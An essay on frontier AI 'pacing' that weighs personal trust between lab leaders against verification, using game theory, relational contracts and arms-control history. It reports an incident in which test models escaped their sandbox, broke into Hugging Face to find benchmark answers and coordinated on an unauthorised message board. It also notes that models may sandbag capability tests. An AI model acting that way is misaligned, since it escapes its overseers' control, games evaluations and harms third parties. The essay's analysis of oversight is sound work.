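# Personal trust and institutional verification in coordinating frontier AI safety

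## What AI developers would have to trust each other to do

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In the United States in 2026, the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They compete hard for customers, staff and investment. During 2026, several of their leaders (the founders, chief executives and chief scientists who can in practice commit a company to a course of action) began to say publicly that the industry should slow down for safety. Many added that no company could sensibly do so alone.

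If they are right, the companies have to coordinate, but people disagree about what the coordination can rest on. Some put their hopes in relationships between the leaders. Others want verification, which means using evidence that does not depend on a company's word to check whether it is keeping a commitment. Still others think rival firms should not settle the matter among themselves and would leave it to public authorities. One recurring worry is that an arrangement may be fragile and collapse when one person leaves or changes their mind. Another is that it may lack legitimacy, because the people deciding have no right to decide and are not accountable to those the decision affects.

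The supporters want what they call pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development altogether, as a pause would. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing a speed, faster when security and resilience are good and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, an indefinite pause is impractical because somebody will invent the technology sooner or later, but slowing down a little might give enough time to get the safeguards right.

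Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. This matters for trust because developers can't keep or break a promise to "pace" until it specifies what they must do. They might promise to hold a training run until safety tests come out well, or to wait a few weeks before using a new model to help build the next one. Most of this happens inside the company. Although rivals can see a product launch, they can't see whether a training run has started or whether a new model is already writing code for its successor.

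### Why not just slow down?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of AI companies that ask for help in slowing down, "They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists this among the main objections to the idea.

The companies reply that the public gains little when one developer slows down alone. Suppose a developer holds back its next model for six months. Its rivals keep building, and the worst dangers come from the most capable systems anyone builds. After six months the frontier is roughly where it would have been anyway, but the companies leading it are the ones that chose not to slow down. The careful developer has lost revenue and influence. Experts likewise told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slows alone risks ceding ground to less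 cautious rivals.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than the people who make it sometimes suggest. A developer that slows down at least reduces the accidents that its own models cause, and companies have slowed down alone. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tightened its security. In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to work on improving the next, and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 may fairly indicate how much more restraint one company would accept if its rivals had to match it than it thinks it can manage alone.

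The same argument recurs between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that the United States could therefore slow down without giving up its position. If Parrack is right, American companies have more room to slow down together than Bessent allows, but any company that slowed down could still be overtaken by one that didn't.

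### From the Hugging Face incident to the September essay

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the growing alarm to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that its models were writing more than 80% of its code.

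In July, OpenAI was testing several models on a hacking benchmark, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. An outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the incident was much larger than first believed. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over six days, and that some 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

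OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an agreement between developers that covered only released products would not have applied to it. An internal team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that misbehaviour was. OpenAI's leadership could therefore have sincerely but wrongly assured a competitor in June that its agents were staying within bounds.

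On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The Next Web counted 1,134 names on the first day, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 on the next. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

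Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". But on the day that Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Rivals could have learned very little from Zhao's signature about what Meta would do.

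By early September, politicians were pressing the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Days later, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

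On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. It means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

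1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it at once, whatever others did.
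2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support. (Competition law generally takes a dim view of rivals who agree to hold back.)
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

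ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of difficulty within the third step. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Until such agreements exist, he wrote, democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows.

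Within nine hours of the essay's publication, the leaders of four fiercely competitive companies had supported the same idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through".

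None of the three posts by Altman, Musk and Hassabis specified a rate, a date or a model that would be held back. Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Musk's three words contained no commitment, and Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Hassabis endorsed a direction. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without the government, and said that otherwise people would know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun the first of the three steps, working with embedded evaluators,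 and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

### Trust and assurance

If Altman were deciding whether to believe Hassabis, he could rely on what the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called assurance, or on what he called trust. Assurance is the expectation that someone will behave well because their incentives favor it. For example, a leader might expect a rival not to cheat because inspectors would catch him and his customers would leave. Trust is the expectation that someone will behave well because of their character and their intentions towards you, when incentives alone would not settle the matter. A leader who believes a rival because he gave his word, and has never broken it in fifteen years, is relying on trust.

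Personal trust is relying on a particular person, because of who they are, to do something that nobody can check. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman included the same condition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which became a standard reference in management research. They defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They proposed that people judge someone trustworthy on three grounds.

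Ability is competence in the matter at hand. A leader who promises to pace development has to know what their company is doing and be able to stop it, even if investors object. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against assuming that leaders have this ability, and good character doesn't make up for lacking it.

Benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, apart from any profit motive. Competitors are likely to have little of it for each other. The leaders of AI companies profess concern for humanity at large, but a leader could feel that concern deeply and still conclude that humanity would be better off if his own company won.

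Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, including keeping one's word. Most of the public argument about the pacing proposals has been about integrity. When critics called the July statement a ploy, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who had signed it, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he knew some of the other signatories and believed that "everyone I know who signed it is sincere". This is ordinary personal trust, and it is reasonable, since he has evidence about those people that outsiders lack. But it covers only the people he knows, and his evidence is about what they believed in July. Beliefs change, and Berkowitz observes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

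Martin says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage. The word "assurance" fits here in Yamagishi's sense, whether or not Martin meant it that way. Both Martin and Axios call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and working through one helps show what trust could and could not do in it.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace or to race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for A overall, including A's interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The same numbers apply to B with the roles reversed.

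| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10 | −20 |
| A races | 14 | 0 |

Both developers prefer mutual pacing (10 each) to mutual racing (0 each). But if one races while the other paces, the racer gets 14 and the other gets −20.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. If A paces, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. If A races, its expected payoff is 14*p*. Pacing is better only when 30*p* − 20 is greater than 14*p*, which requires *p* to be greater than 1.25. Since a probability can't exceed 1, A expects to do better by racing, whatever it believes about B. Even if A is certain that B will pace, it gets 14 from racing and 10 from pacing.

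Suppose verification gives a 0.8 chance of detecting a developer that races while its rival paces, and that detection lowers the developer's payoff by 10. Its expected payoff from racing then falls from 14 to 14 − 0.8 × 10 = 6. The example assumes no penalty when both race, since neither then has a complaint against the other. Pacing now beats racing when 30*p* − 20 is greater than 6*p*, which requires *p* to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. Verification has made pacing a reasonable choice, but only for a developer that is very confident that the other will pace too.

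The remaining obstacle is the loss of 20 that a developer takes if it paces alone. Suppose the checks also give early warning, so that a developer pacing alone finds out quickly and can respond before it has fallen far behind, cutting its loss to 4, say. The expected payoff from pacing becomes 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4. This is greater than the 6*p* expected from not pacing whenever *p* is above 1/2, so a developer now only has to think the other is more likely than not to pace.

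In general, *p* must exceed *L* / (*L* + *E* − 4), where *L* is the lone pacer's loss, *E* is the expected penalty for racing alone, and 4 is the original temptation (14 − 10). If *E* is 4 or less, no value of *p* is high enough. For example, early warning with no penalty leaves pacing exactly 4 points worse than racing, whatever A believes about B. Penalties alone would have to rise sharply to lower the threshold much. With the loss still at 20, the expected penalty would have to triple, from 8 to 24, to bring the threshold down to 1/2.

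Relationships mainly affect *p*. A leader who knows another well, or has just watched him endorse the plan in public, may think the other more likely to follow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, saying it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Verification mainly affects the payoffs. Suppose a friendship raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9. With no checks in place, this changes nothing, because A should race at either value. With detection and a penalty, the threshold is 5/6, so A should race at 0.6 but not at 0.9. If early warning is added as well, A should not race even at 0.6, so the friendship again makes no difference.

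The division is not perfectly clean. A leader who would be ashamed to betray a friend gets less than 14 from doing so, and if shame lowers his payoff by more than 4 points, friendship alone can partly replace a penalty. Developers also meet repeatedly, so one that cheats now can lose the others' cooperation later. Early warning would probably reduce the lone racer's payoff as well as the lone pacer's loss, because a developer that discovers it is pacing alone can start racing again. If early warning brought the lone racer's payoff below 10, no separate penalty would be necessary. Otherwise, embedded evaluators might supply the 0.8 chance of detection, but the penalty of 10 would have to come from customers, investors, a contract or a government.

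## The case for relying on relationships between leaders

When Amodei published his essay in September 2026, no existing institution could run a pacing agreement between AI companies, but the companies' leaders had known each other for years. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that an interviewer had asked Altman the day before why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, but he would not "pre-announce private discussions". Three days after the essay, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that AI companies had been talking privately about creating a new safety body. Any such body has to begin with a few people willing to talk before it exists, so supporters of relationships can fairly claim that other kinds of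 coordination begin in the same way.

The rest of their case is clearest in an emergency. Suppose the head of one developer learns on a Saturday night that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment through a flaw that other companies' systems probably share. Her lawyers will want several days to decide what the company can disclose and to whom. If she knows the head of a rival company well, she can phone him, and he can have people looking for the flaw that night. She can also tell him things she would never put in writing, such as that her security team disagrees about how bad the problem is, or that she wants to stop a training run and her board is resisting. And he knows her well enough to judge how worried she really is.

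A written agreement might not even apply, just as one about released products would have missed the Hugging Face incident. A leader who has promised a friend to warn him of anything dangerous owes him the call whatever the model's status. Such a promise is too vague to enforce in court, but the vagueness lets it cover cases that nobody thought of. (She can only warn him about what she knows, of course.)

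### Who says they trust whom

The case for relying on relationships depends on which leaders are willing to talk to each other. Amodei has been the most explicit about this. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview that Bloomberg published on 17 June, Emily Chang asked how anyone could trust him and Altman to cooperate on existential risk when they had appeared to refuse to hold hands on stage at a summit in India. Amodei blamed the incident on the summit's disorganisation and said it was wrong to think that nobody in the industry trusts anybody. He said that he had known Hassabis for 15 years, that they had worked together on a number of issues, and that "we swap safety ideas all the time".

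He spoke very differently about OpenAI, which he left to co-found Anthropic. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that he couldn't trust someone, that their values were not what they claimed, and that they were not honest. Disagreements over safety were not enough to make him leave, he said, because people at Anthropic disagree with him too.

Amodei gave an earlier, gentler account to Fortune (2023), describing a group inside OpenAI who trusted one another and believed that AI models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give models good values. That account is compatible with his 2026 one, and it supports relying on relationships, since Anthropic grew out of them. But by 2026 he was describing the leadership of his main competitor, and three years of rivalry may well have affected his memory.

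In late February 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, Altman said of Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company", and added that he thought they really cared about safety, as Agarwal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman backs Anthropic amid dispute with Pentagon*. At almost the same time, just after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote a memo to his employees calling many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and OpenAI's messaging "mendacious". Goldman (2026) quotes the leaked memo in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. Altman had called one of Anthropic's advertising campaigns "clearly dishonest".

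Hassabis tends to talk about cooperation in general rather than about particular people, but he has been cutting about Altman at least once. When an interviewer relayed Altman's wish that everyone would agree that AI had already passed human-level general intelligence, Hassabis answered, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," in a conversation published by CMSWire. Even so, he may be the leader the others find easiest to support. When he proposed a standards body for frontier AI in the summer of 2026, Altman and Musk both praised the plan, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Praising his plan is much less than trusting him to hold back a model, but Altman and Musk were suing each other at the time of Amodei's interview, and it is hard to think of another rival both would have praised.

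These remarks are weak evidence of what the leaders privately believe. The leaders all have customers, recruits and regulators listening, and although Amodei wrote the memo for staff, he did so during a bitter week. His friendship with Hassabis is also hard to separate from business. Google sells Anthropic computing power and is one of its biggest backers, so it would have reasons to treat Anthropic decently even if the two men had never met.

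Bad relationships can have effects too. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic has led to a race towards ever more powerful models. If she is right, leaders' feelings about each other matter. But a reconciliation wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because the falling-out produced a second company with its own investors and staff, which would still exist.

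### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

The classic study of this in business is Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay, a law professor at Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He found that companies often left important terms of a deal unsettled and rarely used or threatened legal action when something went wrong. One businessman explained that "you get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem" instead of reading contract clauses to him if you want to do business with him again.

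Macaulay gave several reasons why this worked. Businessmen shared a norm of keeping commitments. Sellers wanted repeat orders and worried about their reputations. People at the two companies also knew each other, sometimes including the top executives, who might sit on the same trade committees or belong to the same country club. The parallel with AI is obvious, but Macaulay thought companies would plan more carefully and want enforceable obligations when a broken promise could do great injury. His example was an airline buying aircraft, since the airline has to answer for a crash. A promise to pace frontier AI looks more like that purchase than like an order for cardboard boxes. It also seems harder to check, because Macaulay's buyers could see whether their goods had arrived.

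Economists later turned the idea of repeat business into a theory. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), describe relational contracts as informal agreements that the parties keep because they value the future relationship. A court can enforce a contract only if the parties have specified in advance what counts as a breach, in terms an outsider can verify. With a relational contract, only the parties themselves have to recognise a breach. This is an advantage for pacing, where nobody has yet managed to write down what the promise would be.

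The payoffs from the worked example show how strong the effect can be. Each developer got 10 if both paced and 0 if both raced, while a developer that raced as the other paced got 14. Now suppose the developers face the same choice every quarter. Let *δ* be the weight A gives to next quarter relative to this one, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends before then. Both pace until one races, after which both always race.

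If A keeps its promise, it expects 10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + … = 10/(1 − *δ*). If it cheats, it gets 14 this quarter and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good when 10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 14, or *δ* ≥ 2/7, about 0.29. Even a very impatient leader would therefore keep his word without inspectors, a contract or a fine. If the game were played only once, he would race whatever he believed about his rival.

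This is the best theoretical result the relationship side has, but it rests on two assumptions. One is that B discovers A's cheating by the end of the quarter. If A can hide it for *k* quarters, A collects 14 each quarter, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 2/7. For a year of concealment, *δ* must be at least 0.73. Relationships may help somewhat, because people who talk often notice sooner when something is off. Staff also carry news between companies. Coxon, for example, had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. But a few dozen people could plausibly keep such a secret for a year.

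The other assumption is that the next quarter will always matter. Some people in the industry think the first company whose AI can improve itself will gain a permanent lead. If racing at the right moment is worth 100 rather than 14, A keeps its promise only when 10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 100, so *δ* must be at least 0.9. The closer a leader thinks he is to that moment, the less future benefit he expects from the friendship, and this is when his rivals most need him to keep his word.

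Russell Hardin, a political theorist, built an account of trust on the same foundation. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that I trust you when I think you have reason to take my interests seriously because they are mine, most often because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, because your interests contain mine. It differs from two people wanting the same thing. Two drivers on a narrow mountain road both want to avoid a collision, so each can count on the other to steer away, but neither does it for the other's sake.

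Hardin also held that trust has three parts: A trusts B to do a particular thing, X. Amodei has known Hassabis for 15 years, has done some work with him and regularly exchanges safety ideas with him. That is good evidence that Hassabis will keep exchanging safety ideas. It is weaker evidence that he would delay a profitable model because he had told Amodei he would, or that Google would let him, since nothing suggests that their friendship has ever been tested in that way.

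Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks trust can go further than Hardin's account allows. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018) he argues that leaders of hostile states can form a bond when they meet face to face. They come to see each other as human beings and to recognize that the other side's threatening behavior may come from fear. Eventually, in his account, each stops calculating the risk of betrayal. His main example of success is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985 and two years later signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles and required intrusive inspections. Historians disagree about how much the friendship mattered compared with Soviet economic trouble, but the order of events helps the case for relationships, because the two leaders had to get along well enough to agree to inspections before any could take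 place.

Wheeler's other cases are less comforting. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. Within months India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil, and the two countries fought a short war. Vajpayee felt betrayed. Sharif has always maintained that his army chief did not tell him about the operation. If so, Vajpayee judged Sharif's intentions correctly but was still wrong to rely on him, because the army could act without Sharif's knowledge.

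### What the rivals have done together

AI companies cooperate on safety, including companies whose leaders distrust each other. In each case, we can ask whether the companies needed personal trust or were only like the drivers on the mountain road.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies looked for misalignment (a model not doing what its developers want) and a tendency to make things up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. A company that publishes a result that favors a competitor is probably testing honestly.

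How much trust OpenAI and Anthropic needed to test each other's models depends on what each company handed over. Goldman writes that they tested the models before release, which would have meant showing a competitor something secret. But Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), which drew on the companies' own posts at the time, describes the models as publicly available, so anyone could buy access. The companies did make a real concession by relaxing some of their safeguards for the tests, but each risked little beyond an embarrassing finding, and each could embarrass the other. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated. The researchers evidently carried on with the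 tests whatever their companies thought of each other, so any personal trust involved was probably between the researchers rather than the chief executives.

The Frontier Model Forum is a more formal arrangement, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them, and dangerous new capabilities. Sharing is in the members' interest because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, and a company that passes on a warning today can expect to receive one later. The agreement binds the companies, so it should survive a change of leader. But the sharing is confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the members pass on. Warnings about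 hackers are also much easier to share than training schedules.

Personal trust can hardly explain cooperation on a larger scale. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter in August 2026 warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Most of those companies' leaders have presumably never met.

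One example is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Both are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

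This was serious restraint by two companies that compete for scientific prestige, and Amodei had said six months earlier that he couldn't trust the people at the other company. But restraint was in both companies' interest. Their own systems depend on the cryptography, and neither would gain much from being the company that broke the internet's security. As far as the statement shows, neither had to share its methods with the other. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which may have made agreement easier because neither can easily claim to have been first.

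The government was involved throughout, too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated Saturday's statements to avoid repeating a chaotic week, in which apparently conflicting warnings left even cybersecurity experts unsure how bad the threat was. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly reminded the companies of their commitment to act responsibly under the White House accord. The two companies managed the central task without any obvious friendship, though friendlier relations might have prevented some of the confusion.

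Supporters of relying on relationships could reply that these are easy cases, because a company gains little by withholding a warning about hackers. A company that cheats on pacing does gain something, so shared interest may not be enough and personal trust might also be needed. I think this reply is right in principle, but none of these examples tests it. The rivals in them had little to gain by cheating, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether Amodei and Hassabis could hold each other to a promise when cheating would benefit one of them.

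### The companies outside the circle

Trust of this kind extends only to some leaders, but a pacing agreement must also cover the others. Amodei told Bloomberg that there were "players outside Anthropic who I trust", but he named only Hassabis, and OpenAI was plainly not among them. Hassabis acknowledged the difficulty in remarks that Fortune (2026) published in April, saying "We're only one actor in this now" and adding that there were five or six other leaders, as well as the Chinese labs.

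The chance that every rival paces falls quickly as the group grows. In the worked example with detection and a penalty, A needed to be at least 5/6, or about 83%, sure that B would pace. Suppose instead that A has six rivals and suffers the same loss if any one of them races. If A is 90% sure of each, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six pace is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which is well below that threshold. A would have to be about 97% sure of each rival to reach it. If A is 90% sure of five rivals but only 50% sure of the sixth, the chance falls to about 30%. Real decisions are not independent, since a company is more likely to pace if it sees the others doing so, and this makes the true figure higher. But the chance that all six pace still can't exceed the chance that the least trusted rival does.

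Even the relationship with Google is less secure than it sounds. Hassabis is now Google DeepMind's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has taken over the lab (The Information, *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*). Amodei can't judge Kavukcuoglu from having known Hassabis for fifteen years.

Amodei has an answer to the problem of selective trust. He told Bloomberg that "the trustworthy actors need to get together" and put the untrustworthy ones in a position where they have to adopt the same standards. This works partly by example. Anthropic took up interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, and Google DeepMind then did the same. It also works through embarrassment, because once most of the industry is doing the right thing, the remaining companies look bad if they don't. Amodei said that such companies often go along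 grudgingly while pretending to do something different. On this view, coordination can start with a few leaders who trust each other, as long as the others care about their reputations.

The events of September fit this account fairly well. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei didn't need to trust Altman for that to happen. But Altman may not have needed much pressure. Oreskovic cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees earlier that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, possibly in coordination with other labs.

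Embarrassment also works only if people can see who is falling short. Everyone can see whether a company has let evaluators in, but not whether it has quietly started a training run that it promised to delay. A leader willing to break that promise would also be willing to pretend he had kept it. It's also unclear whether Chinese developers would feel much pressure from a group of American executives who had decided among themselves which companies were trustworthy. Amodei's answer may therefore get reluctant companies to accept checks, but it can't replace them.

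## The case for verification

Amodei doesn't trust OpenAI's leadership, but for some promises he wouldn't need to. Suppose OpenAI promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, as Anthropic does. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could tell Amodei how many days passed between the end of the model's training and its first work on its successor. He could rely on that answer even if Altman were dishonest, as long as the records were genuine.

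A promise that works this way can also stay in force after the people who made it leave. Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor at Google DeepMind, would inherit any evaluators and logs that Hassabis had agreed to. The promise can extend to a Chinese developer whose chief executive no American rival has met. A company can also show the results to members of the public who don't know its leaders.

Checks help honest parties too. Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections and never convinced the United States. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this contributed to the 2003 war. A developer that was pacing but couldn't prove it would have a milder version of the same problem. Its rivals would probably assume it was racing, and race as well.

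### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to go further and make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. For example, "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before we released it" is specific enough to check, unlike "We take safety seriously."

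"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) compared AI developers to aircraft manufacturers. Passengers trust a plane because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety. The report looked for ways a developer could verify, among other things, that its competitors would follow best practices rather than cut corners. Its recommendations show how few ways of verifying such claims existed at the time. It recommended that a task force research how to conduct and fund outside audits, and that at least one lab estimate in detail how much computing power a single project used.

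A pacing agreement could involve several kinds of claim that need different checks. For claims about what a model can do, the natural check is to let outsiders test it. But tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find this problem throughout the subject in *Verification for International AI Governance*. If a model fails to design a dangerous virus, it may be unable to, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may be underperforming on purpose. Outsiders also can't test a model they don't know exists.

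Testing a finished model won't reveal whether the company followed its own safety process. To find that out, auditors or embedded evaluators have to read the records and interview staff to learn who approved the model, what they knew and whether anyone overruled them. Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Computing power is easier to check than data or algorithms because chips take up space and use electricity, whereas the other two can be carried on a memory stick. A developer's computing power is also finite, so the more of it the developer can account for, the less is left for anything secret.

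Incident reporting is harder to verify, because the evidence often stays inside the company. Outsiders could hardly have known about the misbehaviour that a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026. Checking that a company reports its incidents therefore requires activity logs that staff can't secretly edit, and insiders who are free to speak.

The speed of internal progress, which pacing aims to control, is the hardest thing to check. Amodei included speed limits in his November outline for legislation, but AI progress has no agreed unit of measurement. An agreement could instead set limits on things inspectors can count, such as the days between finishing a model and using it for research, or the computing power used for experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a stricter rule, under which companies could keep serving their existing models but not do research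 that advances the frontier. All such rules have the same weakness, which is that a clever idea can speed up progress as much as a bigger data centre, and a few researchers may be able to find one with very little computing power.

### Six layers of checks

By 2025 researchers were planning for a harder case, in which one government checks another that is determined to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale work, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Each party declares which chips it owns and what it has used them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work is what ran, that it followed the rules, that no other substantial work ran in the known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification tools, each of which could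 in principle do all of this.

AI chips can provide one layer of verification. A chip with the right security features runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work that a remote party can check, a process called attestation. Such chips could also block prohibited work, so a hidden data centre full of them would be useless for cheating.

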